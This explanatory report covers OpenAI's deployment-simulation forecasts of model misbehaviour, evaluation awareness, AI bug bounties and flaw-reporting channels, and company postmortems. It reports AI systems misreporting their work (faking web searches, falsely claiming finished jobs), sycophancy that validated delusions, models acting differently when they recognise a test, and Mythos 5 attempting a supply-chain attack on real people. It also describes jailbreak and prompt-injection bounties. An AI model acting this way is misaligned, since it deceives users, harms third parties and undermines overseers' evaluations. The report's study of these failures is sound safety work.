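The researchers first take a random sample of recent conversations between users and an earlier model. After software removes identifying details, they cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The unreleased model then writes the next reply.

An automated audit searches these replies for unlisted kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers add the important ones to their list. For each category, they write instructions for a grader, a language model that decides whether a reply belongs in it. They then freeze the instructions so that nobody can change a definition to fit the outcome. The forecast is the share of simulated replies that the grader flags. After release, the same grader applies the same instructions to the new model's real replies.

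The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with four "Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Of the 20 categories, 11 concern harmful content, such as hate or replies that reinforce a user's delusions. The other nine mostly concern deceptive or evasive behaviour, such as inventing the result of a web search or falsely claiming to have finished a job.

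This list includes few ordinary mistakes, which are the subject of most laboratory experiments. A "fabricated fact" counts only if the model's reasoning indicates that the statement is untrue. The sample also excludes business accounts, other companies' products built on the models, and any conversation with an attached file. The study would exclude a hospital assistant that leaves out allergies listed in attached notes for all of these reasons.

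### How close the forecasts came

Williams and colleagues score each forecast by its multiplicative error, the larger of the predicted and real rates divided by the smaller. The least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, so the error was about 21.

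The choice of measure affects which forecasting errors look serious. The forecast for fabricated facts was off by 195 cases per 100,000, compared with 33.5 for calculator hacking, but its multiplicative error was only 2.5. The researchers prefer the multiplicative measure because they care most about errors that change the expected scale of a harm, though someone counting deceived users might reasonably prefer the absolute difference.

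Most forecasts were much closer than the worst one. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's announcement of the method, puts the median error at 1.5, which would mean predicting 15 cases where ten occurred. But a forecaster who did no work could simply predict that each rate would stay where it was with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, some of the results were as follows, with rates per 100,000 replies:

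| Misbehaviour | Previous model's real rate | Simulated forecast | GPT-5.4's real rate | Error of "same as last time" | Error of simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
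| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 3.2 | 21 |

Overall, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming that rates would stay the same as last time. It did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score, which measured how improbable each forecast made the real counts, was no better. It did better in eight of the 11 categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. That is still useful, since a developer about to release a new model most needs to know what will be different. However, the developer can't tell beforehand which categories will change, and so can't know when to trust the simulation over the old figures.

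The paper also reports a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and real rates, on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of misbehaviour category and model. This is less impressive than it sounds because some kinds of misbehaviour are more than 100 times as common as others, and the common ones mostly stay common from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 when the simulation is used to predict the rates, and 0.87 when the previous model's rates are used instead.

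The timing also weakens the claim to foresight. The team registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts, which came too late to warn anyone. The March forecasts showed no statistically significant advantage over either comparison method. For the earlier models, the team applied the method in retrospect.

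### Ordinary prompts against troublesome ones

The other rival method used "Challenging Prompts", real user messages that OpenAI had kept because they made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI uses these prompts in its launch decisions. If a new model fails on more of them than its predecessor did, one would naturally predict that it will also misbehave more often in use.

In the harmful-content categories covered by both the simulation and the troublesome prompts, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the troublesome prompts did so in seven (54%). Across all tracked categories that changed that much, including the deceptive ones, the simulation was right 84% of the time. When smaller changes in the shared categories were included, the gap narrowed, with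 the simulation right in 20 of 27 cases and the troublesome prompts in 16.

Three of the six misses by the troublesome prompts concern extremist content. Every model had a failure rate of 0.0% on those prompts, so they indicated no change each time the real rate moved, which counted as a miss. Without extremism, the troublesome prompts are right seven times out of ten, compared with nine out of ten for the alternative. A test that every model passes is useless for forecasting a change, but that is a different fault from indicating a change in the wrong direction.

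Old failures can also mislead when a new model no longer fails on the same prompts but still fails on others. In the case of help with non-violent crime, unsafe replies to prompts on which earlier models had failed fell from 7.7% with GPT-5.2 to zero with GPT-5.4. From this and earlier results, the researchers calculated an expected rate of 0.7 per 100,000 in real use. The actual rate was 11.4, close to the simulation's prediction of 12.0.

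The simulation's frequency estimates were also more accurate in six of the nine shared categories. The team doesn't treat this comparison as confirmed because it corrected an error in the rival estimates after seeing the outcomes.

### Finding a failure that nobody had listed

Forecasting rates helps only with misbehaviour that somebody already tracks. The simulation can also reveal behaviour that was absent from the original conversations, because the new model writes the replies. Calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, was the only significant new form of misalignment (conduct the model's makers did not intend) that the team knew of in ordinary ChatGPT use during the study. The researchers' audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 release detected it.

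The audit found calculator hacking only in retrospect. OpenAI's announcement says at one point that the method surfaced this behaviour before release, but elsewhere it says, as the paper does, that the audit *would have* done so. Finding one fairly common behaviour is also weak evidence of what an audit can find. For GPT-5.4, the team predicted that no new misalignment would occur more than about once in 35,000 replies, and its audit of real conversations found none. This result assumes that the audit catches anything that appears at least ten times in the sample.

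### Where the simulation differed from real use

Forecasts can fail because users change what they ask or because the simulated environment differs from the real one. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4, so any difference from its real record had to come from the simulation. The simulation was the main source of the largest errors. With a perfect imitation of the real environment, the worst error would have fallen from 21 to about 2.5.

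The researchers suspect that the main cause was their use of different software from the live product's to generate replies, a problem they have since fixed. Changes in what users ask still matter. Rates of misbehaviour typically varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, though OpenAI also adjusted the product during those weeks, which complicates the comparison. The team sampled conversations from a long period and now thinks that the most recent ones might have been better.

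Agents, models that carry out tasks using software tools, are harder to simulate. One task can involve hundreds of actions, each depending on files and websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to prevent. So the researchers used a second language model to simulate the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees.

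To measure realism, the researchers asked another model to pick the real session from a pair. The judging model mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra help. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services. A replay of GPT-5.4's sessions through GPT-5.4 then gave rates of misbehaviour close to the real ones, though this is an easier test than forecasting the behaviour of a new model.

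### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a further problem for conventional tests. To measure it, Williams and colleagues gave a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 the records of various tasks and asked whether each came from real use or a test. For every conventional test, it classed at least 98.9% of the records as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it misclassified mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

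A model that can say whether it is being evaluated when asked may not raise the question during a task, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning. The model stated that it was being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from alignment tests, depending on the test, and in 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about oversight in general in 62% to 76% of the alignment samples and 0.12% of real conversations. Every simulated rate was within 2.6 times the real one.

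Other models can also detect that they are being tested, and may not disclose it. *Evaluation Awareness*, a briefing from the policy institute IAPS, cites tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026), in the South China Morning Post, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to near American levels within months. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI (2026) found in December that many properties that help monitors catch misbehaviour were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

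How much a model's awareness of being tested distorts a forecast depends on how that awareness changes its behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, both in safety tests and in similar real situations at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests than in real use, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when they knew they were being tested.

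Telling an agent that it was being tested made no significant difference to its results, but telling it what the test measured changed them substantially, for better or worse depending on whether the description was correct. The gaps were largest in the models that most often stated the test's purpose incorrectly. A developer who relied on these tests would have forecast too much misbehaviour.

A small experiment on another company's model, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), found the reverse. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took forbidden shortcuts in 34% of runs of a task designed to tempt it, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Its predecessor's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and the author calls it very tentative. The added sentence also hinted at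 what the test measured, so the result may fit Hsu and Arnesen's finding better than it first appears.

To predict real use from test results, a forecaster needs to know how far, and in which direction, recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, as well as how often models recognise tests. Anthropic examines its models' internal activity for signs that recognition affected a concrete choice. It found them in 43% of audit transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% from Opus 5.5 and 35% from Mythos 5.1. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the change in behaviour.

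### What an outsider can achieve with public data

Few outsiders can see a company's conversations with its users, so Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Its compilers gave people free access to older ChatGPT models in exchange for permission to publish their anonymised chats. Williams's team had three newer models each reply to 100,000 of these conversations and compared the results with real use.

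Forecasts based on WildChat had an average multiplicative error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider could therefore produce a rough ranking of risks, but would often choose the wrong model.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either, which matters for categories such as fabricated facts. When the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the average error in the deceptive categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. So in this experiment at least, relying on old conversations reduced an outsider's accuracy about as much as not seeing the reasoning did.

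These results may be too favourable for two reasons. WildChat's conversations came from ChatGPT users, so they may predict the behaviour of OpenAI's models better than that of other companies' models. An outsider can also calculate a forecast but cannot learn how accurate it was, because only the developer can measure the real rate after release.

Williams and colleagues ask other laboratories to run the same check on their own conversations, testing how well public data predict their models' behaviour. The results would show whether outsiders can use one public collection to compare companies. Anthropic's evidence on evaluation awareness concerns a separate question, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

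### Users' questions in the developer's hands

The study varied the source of the prompts and used the same kind of grader to judge every simulated reply. Nobody in the study was asked for a prediction, so these figures don't show that developers foresee failures better than red teamers or outsiders.

OpenAI's advantage came from seeing what its users, taken together, asked the chatbot to do. This is little evidence of whether users could have predicted the failures themselves. Even at the real rate of calculator hacking, a user who received 500 replies would have had about a 16% chance of seeing it, and would then have had to realise that the supposed search was only a calculation.

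The 54% score also doesn't measure the skill of red teamers, because the troublesome prompts were old messages from users, whereas a red teamer invents new attacks and adapts them to the model's answers. But the result is evidence against using a collection of past successful attacks to judge how common a failure will be, a mistake that a red team's client could easily make.

Developers also did less well in the study than its best figures suggest. OpenAI already had the conversations when it released GPT-5.1, and by its own analysis they could have revealed calculator hacking, but no one had yet built a way to use them to foresee failures. OpenAI has since used what it learned from simulations to guide repairs.

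### Why developers still need people to attack the model

A rate counts mild and severe cases in a category equally, and some failures are so severe that they should be found before they happen in real use. OpenAI doesn't expect the simulation to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurred once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million would have about a 10% chance of including it. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend using simulation alongside adversarial testing, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists both among the company's methods.

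A test of hacking skill that AISI ran in July 2026 exposed one severe failure. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to carry out a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against real people who had no part in the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

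Replaying everyday chats probably would not have revealed this behaviour, since few of them give a model both the tools and a reason to attack a stranger's software. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Hsu and Arnesen's results show that models can behave worse in tests than in real use, which is a reason not to use the test to estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. For a failure this serious, though, knowing that it can happen may be enough to justify a safeguard.

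Williams and colleagues suggest that future simulations could include extra conversations of the riskier kinds and then correct the estimated rates for the added risk. That would help with rare failures that past conversations can trigger, but not with dangers that depend on an ability the old model lacked. Users had no reason to ask the old model for something it couldn't do, so someone has to think of those requests before users make them.

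## Bug bounties and flaw reports from outsiders

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for reports of valid flaws. AI companies can use one to find requests their own staff didn't think of that might make a model fail. Companies have made such offers since 1995, when Netscape invited people to look for flaws in an early version of its web browser, according to Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*. Each report has a date, an author and a verdict, so bounties produce better records of outsiders' warnings than most other sources do. But the company decides which warnings it will pay for, and this determines much of what people look for.

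### From submission to payment

The company first publishes a scope, which lists the products people may test and the kinds of flaw that can earn money. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages after that. A researcher finds a flaw and submits a report, reviewers check it, the company fixes the flaw, and the researcher gets paid. Many companies use a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, which handles the reports and often does the first sorting, known as triage.

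Reviewers can reject a report even when the flaw is real. The flaw may fall outside the program's scope, have too little impact, or be in another company's software. Someone else may also have reported it already, and usually only the first person gets paid. The second report is recorded as a rejection even though it was just as correct.

Zheng and colleagues compared pairs of similar reports on HackerOne that had received different verdicts, and found that reporters with better records tended to do better in borderline cases. Some programmes now restrict how newcomers can report flaws. Node.js no longer accepts reports through its HackerOne form from researchers without a track record, and tells them to contact its security team over Slack instead (*New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports*, 2026). If an AI company adopted the same rule, a nurse who had noticed a missing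 allergy would lack the track record needed to use the form.

### What AI companies pay for

In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for harms that don't count as ordinary security holes. Much of the program concerns agents. For example, it pays for reports of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that takes control of someone's agent and makes it leak private information. To qualify, the attack must work at least half the time. An attack that works one time in ten would not qualify, even though an attacker who reached 1,000 agents with it would hijack about 100.

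OpenAI excludes jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its own rules, except in occasional private campaigns. It will consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy. An omitted allergy might qualify, but only if the nurse could show that a specific fix was needed.

Google has published more results. It began paying for reports of flaws in generative AI in October 2023, and *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) counts more than 140 reports in roughly the first year. About one in six led a product team to make a change, and Google paid out more than $50,000. Google excluded jailbreaks from the program because they usually affect only the person who types them, staff struggle to tell whether two of them are the same, and there may be infinitely many.

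Brown and Jaycox also write that reviewers who can't reproduce a failure don't know whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken, or the failure happens about once in a hundred tries. If a failure happens once in 100 tries, a reviewer who tries 20 times has an 82% chance of never seeing it. Triage therefore tends to miss the rare failures that ordinary testing also misses.

Google started a separate bug bounty programme for AI in 2025. The programme accepts three of the four kinds of prompt attack that Google defines and sends complaints about harmful content elsewhere, according to Longpre and colleagues. heise online's *Google* reports that the company paid $890,000 for AI flaws in 2025. Much of that came from one event in Tokyo, where invited researchers filed more than 70 reports and earned over $400,000, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. That is roughly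 $5,700 a report, compared with about $360 in the first year. Because Google chose these researchers, the difference is weak evidence about outsiders in general.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* is narrower. People must apply to join, and the company pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets detailed answers to many forbidden questions about biological threats. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and need permission to publish a finding, even after Anthropic has resolved it. Anthropic also takes reports of jailbreaks related to hacking in its model Fable 5. Neither company reports its program's results alongside the terms.

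Most bug bounties cover products already in use, so a report may arrive after the harm has begun. In 2022 the security company Sophos paid $20,000 for a report of a flaw in its firewall and later discovered that attackers had been exploiting it before the report came in. In a 2024 bounty round, by contrast, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for attacks on a safety system it had not yet released, so anyone who succeeded would have found a flaw before the system was deployed.

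Under all three sets of terms, a bounty hunter has little reason to look for an invented refund policy or a missing allergy.

### Two days at DEF CON

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes in unusual detail a bounty with a much wider scope. In August 2024, at the DEF CON hacking conference, 495 people spent two days looking for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. They filed 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 on offer.

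The organisers counted any unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated purpose as a flaw. To state that purpose, they wrote a model card, a document describing what a model is for and how well it works, and included claims they knew the model couldn't meet. According to the card, OLMo supported all common uses of language models, while a second model, WildGuard, filtered out harmful requests and replies. Participants had to show that a failure mattered, support it with evidence and explain how it contradicted the card. The software logged every prompt and reply, so nobody could submit only the failures.

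Reviewers sent most reports back at the first stage because the flaw seemed insignificant. Most commonly, the participant had produced one example of a well-known failure without showing that the model failed systematically. When a system's answers vary at random, a single bad answer may only confirm an error rate that its developers expect.

One participant, whom the paper calls the security engineer, began by submitting a series of such single examples. They got past the filter, but the panel wouldn't accept them as proof of a flaw. The panel then introduced a $50 payment for interesting single examples, alongside $500 for systematic failures. The $50 payment encouraged him to continue, but it also drew many jailbreaks that people could mass-produce and submit for $50 each. At the end of the first day, the panel stopped paying for single jailbreaks.

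Both refusals frustrated the engineer. After several conversations with the panel, he learned to show that the filter failed across many cases, and he won two $500 payments and a $1,000 prize for the best body of work. He took home $2,350, nearly a third of all the money paid. He had the same vantage point throughout those two days, but the rules changed and he produced different evidence.

A second participant, a policy researcher with a background in testing neural networks, started from the model card, which seemed to be worded broadly enough to include legal advice. OLMo readily gave legal advice when asked, and some of it was wrong or made up. The panel changed the card to rule out that use.

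The researcher usefully connected a known failure to a specific promise about OLMo, but did not foresee a new failure. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, already listed two cases in which lawyers had filed court papers citing precedents that ChatGPT and Google's Bard had reportedly invented. Other OLMo documentation, which the participants hadn't seen, disclaimed legal advice. The organisers had also overclaimed on purpose, so the episode is poor evidence that the developers had overlooked the danger.

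McGregor and colleagues write that the new wording makes responsible users much less likely to repeat the lawyers' mistake. They didn't test this claim, and the wording can only help users who read the model card.

The invented precedents had harmed clients and courts without anyone attacking the model. But the vast majority of reports at DEF CON concerned the filter, as one might expect from hackers. The panel thinks it could judge all 200 reports partly because the participants had similar experience. Reports from doctors or lawyers would have needed specialist reviewers, and the paper advises companies to consider prohibiting any use for which they can't judge reports.

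The reports also led the panel to an error in the event's setup. The software connected WildGuard to OLMo more permissively than the panel had expected. Participants couldn't see the setting, but many of their reports directly or indirectly reflected it. As in the circuit-board factory, people without access to the internals noticed the symptom and helped those with access find the cause.

### How many reports prove valid

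About a quarter of the reports HackerOne received in March 2026 were valid, according to *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis* (Rice, 2026). The platform received 46,947 submissions that month, 76% more than a year earlier. Rice co-founded HackerOne, which sells help with sorting reports.

Individual programmes vary far more. At curl, a widely used free tool for transferring data, the share of reports that the maintainers confirmed fell from above 15% to below 5% in 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports* (2026). Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, reported in his blog post *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that the share had recovered by April 2026.

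| Programme | Period | Share that passed | What passing meant | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackerOne, all customers | March 2026 | about 25% | valid and exploitable | Rice |
| curl | before 2025 | over 15% | confirmed security flaw | Computer Weekly |
| curl | 2025 | under 5% | confirmed security flaw | Computer Weekly |
| curl | spring 2026 | 15–16% | confirmed security flaw | daniel.haxx.se |
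| Google, generative AI | first year, to late 2024 | about 17% | led to a change in a product | Brown and Jaycox |
| Google, open-source software | 2025 | 32% | earned a reward | heise online |
| Sophos | since December 2017 | 19% | earned a reward | Sophos |

The shares in the table measure different things, and only Google's first-year figure covers AI products alone. They resemble precision, the share of warnings that prove right, but a program can accept a report of a flaw that never affects a user, and it can reject a report of a real fault. Another post on daniel.haxx.se describes 45 findings from an AI scanner. The maintainers confirmed five as security flaws and judged another 36 to be ordinary bugs. A bounty limited to security would have rejected those 36, although users might have run into some of them.

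A rate calculated from published reports would be very different. Zheng and colleagues collected 9,942 reports that HackerOne's customers had made public, and 86% of them were valid. Companies presumably have less reason to publish the reports they reject.

Bounty hunters report everyday failures when customers want them reported. HackerOne (2026) found that valid reports of AI flaws grew by 222% in two years, and those about misinformation by 455%. But these increases may have started from very small numbers, and the number of AI products on the platform has presumably grown too.

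### When AI writes the reports

In early 2026, the curl project received seven reports in 16 hours, and none of them identified a security flaw. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, closed the paid bounty at the end of January and reopened reporting through HackerOne in March without cash rewards. By April, reports were arriving about twice as often as in 2025. Almost all of them showed signs of AI help, and most were very good.

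The end of the payments may not fully explain the improvement, because AI models also got better over the same months, and Stenberg had told Computer Weekly that money alone didn't explain the bad reports. Other programs fared worse. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* describes three weeks in March when submissions to Bugcrowd more than quadrupled, most of them false or of low quality. *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) reports that Google suspended its paid bounty for open-source software in October, saying that the vast majority of automated submissions were invalid.

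Lee (2026), who runs HackerOne's triage, writes in *Navigating the AI Wave* that the company received 130% more reports in the third quarter than a year earlier, yet the share of useful ones was improving. By then HackerOne required proof of identity from anyone seeking a bounty, and its AI agents were closing nearly half of all reports as duplicates, spam or other clear-cut cases. Lee says the agents are at least as accurate as human analysts on these cases. AI may be less accurate on harder ones. When Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-5, now an old model, to sort valid reports from invalid ones, it accepted about 72% of the invalid ones.

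False reports also take more work to check than they used to. Sophos engineers spent part of a weekend trying to reproduce a vivid report that turned out to be entirely fabricated. Meanwhile, HackerOne's count of valid reports that customers had yet to resolve rose by 131% between 2024 and 2026.

AI help also makes a bounty record harder to use as evidence about the people who send reports. *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (Wordfence, 2026) found that the share of reports to Wordfence whose senders said they had used AI rose from 16% to about 66%. Stenberg noticed that some reporters pasted his questions into a chatbot and sent back its answers. Such a person may send a correct report without understanding the flaw. When many people run similar tools on the same public code, they also produce duplicates, so many reporters may represent only a few distinct points of view.

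### Where reports get lost

Many warnings never reach a reviewer. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, including those of AI developers, security agencies and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts. They identified five weaknesses, and the nurse in the missing-allergy example could encounter four of them.

Someone who notices a problem with an AI assistant might not know that a reporting channel exists. Even many researchers who look for AI flaws were unaware of their options, particularly at OpenAI and Anthropic. A person who found a channel would have to work out whether it accepted their kind of problem, because each system uses different categories. Only three of the 12 systems would let them remain anonymous, which could matter if their employer had chosen the assistant.

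The forms have between 7 and 53 fields, but most have no specific field for details that engineers need, such as the model's version and whether the person reached it directly or through another company's product. A nurse reporting a flaw may not know either detail. Her report may well go no further than its first recipient, since Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models could have the same flaw.

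The fifth weakness is that few of the systems warn people that evidence may itself be illegal. A person who reports that a model produced sexual images of children may commit an offence by keeping or attaching the images.

The survey compares forms and experts' opinions but did not follow individual reports, so it can't show how many are lost at each stage. The experts came from AI companies, universities, security bodies and similar organisations, and ordinary users probably find the process harder than they do. The researchers' own system, FLARE-AI, has six required questions and can send one report to several recipients. They have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

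### Outsiders compared with staff

The best-known count of what outsiders contribute comes from *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013), which examined three years of bounties for the web browsers Chrome and Firefox. Paid outsiders found 28% of the repaired flaws listed in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's. Google paid about $580,000 for 501 flaws, while Mozilla, which makes Firefox, paid about $570,000 for 190. Google varied its rewards and occasionally paid a great deal, whereas Mozilla paid a fixed sum. The payment rules may have affected how many flaws outsiders found, but the browsers also differed.

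A quarter of the known flaws is a substantial contribution, but it doesn't show which group was better at finding them. The two groups didn't spend equal time looking, and the advisories leave out flaws that staff fixed before release. Both browsers also have public source code, so outsiders could inspect much more of them than they can of most commercial AI models.

Even this comparison is rarely possible with newer figures. Sophos says it has paid outsiders for 1,343 flaws since 2017, but gives no total for flaws found by its staff. It argues that staff should now have the advantage, because they can use AI on the source code and test systems, while outsiders work from the finished product.

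A company could get a better comparison from the duplicates that bounties normally reject. Suppose that staff list 60 flaws before a bounty opens, and outsiders then report 30 valid ones, 15 of which are already on the list. The outsiders have found a quarter of the staff's flaws. If they found the same share of all the flaws, there must be 120. Biologists estimate animal populations in this way, by marking some animals and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. With m flaws found by staff, n by outsiders and k by both:

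estimated total = m × n / k

In this example, staff would have coverage of 50% and outsiders 25%. The calculation assumes that a flaw found by one group is no more likely than any other flaw to be found by the second. But both groups probably notice the same conspicuous flaws, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small, so the calculation would overstate both groups' coverage. The estimate also covers only the kinds of flaw that people were looking for. If staff and outsiders spend all their time attacking the content filter, neither group will find the missing allergy.

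## User complaints, support desks and company postmortems

Few people who run into a fault will write the kind of report that a bug bounty accepts. They are more likely to press a thumbs-down button, complain on a forum or contact support, and the company then has to work out whether anything is wrong. Sometimes it later publishes a postmortem, which explains what happened and why nobody caught it earlier. Three postmortems give enough dates to compare what users, staff and tests detected. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) concerns a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers bugs in its model Claude in August and September 2025, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers a programming tool that got worse in March and April 2026.

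| | ChatGPT, 2025 | Claude, 2025 | Claude Code, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes released | 24–25 April | 5, 25 and 26 August | 4 March, 26 March, 16 April |
| Signs before release | Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off | None reported | Tests showed a slight loss from the first change |
| Users' reports | Within days | From early August | From early March |
| Company's inquiry | Watched early use on 26–27 April | Opened in late August | Began in early March |
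| Main repairs | From 27 April | 2–16 September | 7, 10 and 20 April |

Apart from the testers' unease about ChatGPT and the test result for Claude Code, everything in the table is detection after release.

### ChatGPT's flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. The new version endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive acts. Its results on OpenAI's standard tests had looked good. OpenAI had also given it to a small number of users in an A/B test, and their ratings and habits, compared with those of other users, suggested that they liked it. Some of the experts who try each model by hand said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the trial users' response.

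The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday, staff watching early use and feedback could see the model was behaving badly, and late that night they changed its system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

Accounts differ on how much the testers foresaw. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers worried more about tone and style. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone found the update too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. Calling a model sycophantic identifies the failure, whereas "slightly off" would fit almost any later fault. Neither account gives the number of earlier updates that had also felt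 off but turned out fine, so we can't calculate how often the testers' warnings were right.

Some signs of trouble came even earlier, in March, when OpenAI's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails, according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, by the Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The senders said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. They were thanking the company, so a support desk that sorted its mail into complaints and compliments would have filed these warnings as compliments.

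### Bugs that reached only some users

On 5 August 2025, Anthropic's systems began sending some requests for its model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations, which made the replies worse. At first this affected 0.8% of the model's requests. Two more bugs followed later that month. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other could exclude the most likely next word from a model's options.

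On 29 August, a change in how Anthropic distributed traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. Complaints jumped on the day of the change, but staff didn't immediately connect the two because they considered such changes routine.

Users' reports contradicted each other because the fault was unevenly spread. Once a conversation had reached the wrong server, later messages in it usually went there too. If all conversations were equally long and every misrouted one stayed misrouted, a 0.8% error rate would mean that one conversation in 125 was poor throughout and the other 124 were normal. Customers could therefore honestly disagree about whether the product was broken.

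Anthropic's evaluations did not show the decline that users described, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company had the production traffic, but its privacy rules restrict when engineers can read conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback.

The engineers had seen one of the symptoms in December 2024, when they noticed that Claude sometimes dropped the most probable next word and added a workaround. They removed the workaround the following August, believing they had fixed the underlying cause, but this exposed a second bug that the workaround had been hiding. After undoing the change for the Haiku 3.5 model, they noticed complaints about Opus 3 that fitted the same bug, and undid it there too.

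### Claude Code and the staff who didn't see the fault

Claude Code writes and edits computer programs. In February 2026, some users told Anthropic that it could think for so long that the screen seemed frozen. On 4 March the company reduced the default amount of thinking from high to medium. It knew from its own tests that this would make the tool slightly less capable and much faster. The developers had therefore foreseen the loss but misjudged how much users would mind. People soon reported that the tool felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. Both sets of complaints were accurate, but Anthropic couldn't learn from the complaints about delay how much quality people would give up for speed.

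The second change, on 26 March, was meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it keep clearing the reasoning at every later turn, so Claude gradually lost the record of the reasons for its actions. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and the staff's own use of the product.

Anthropic's staff had trouble reproducing the fault in Claude Code because of an experiment running only inside the company and a separate change to how the tool displayed reasoning. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* states that employees were using different builds from customers. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact public version. About six months earlier, in October 2025, OpenAI had put all its employees on the public setup of its rival programming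 tool, Codex, after complaints about that tool.

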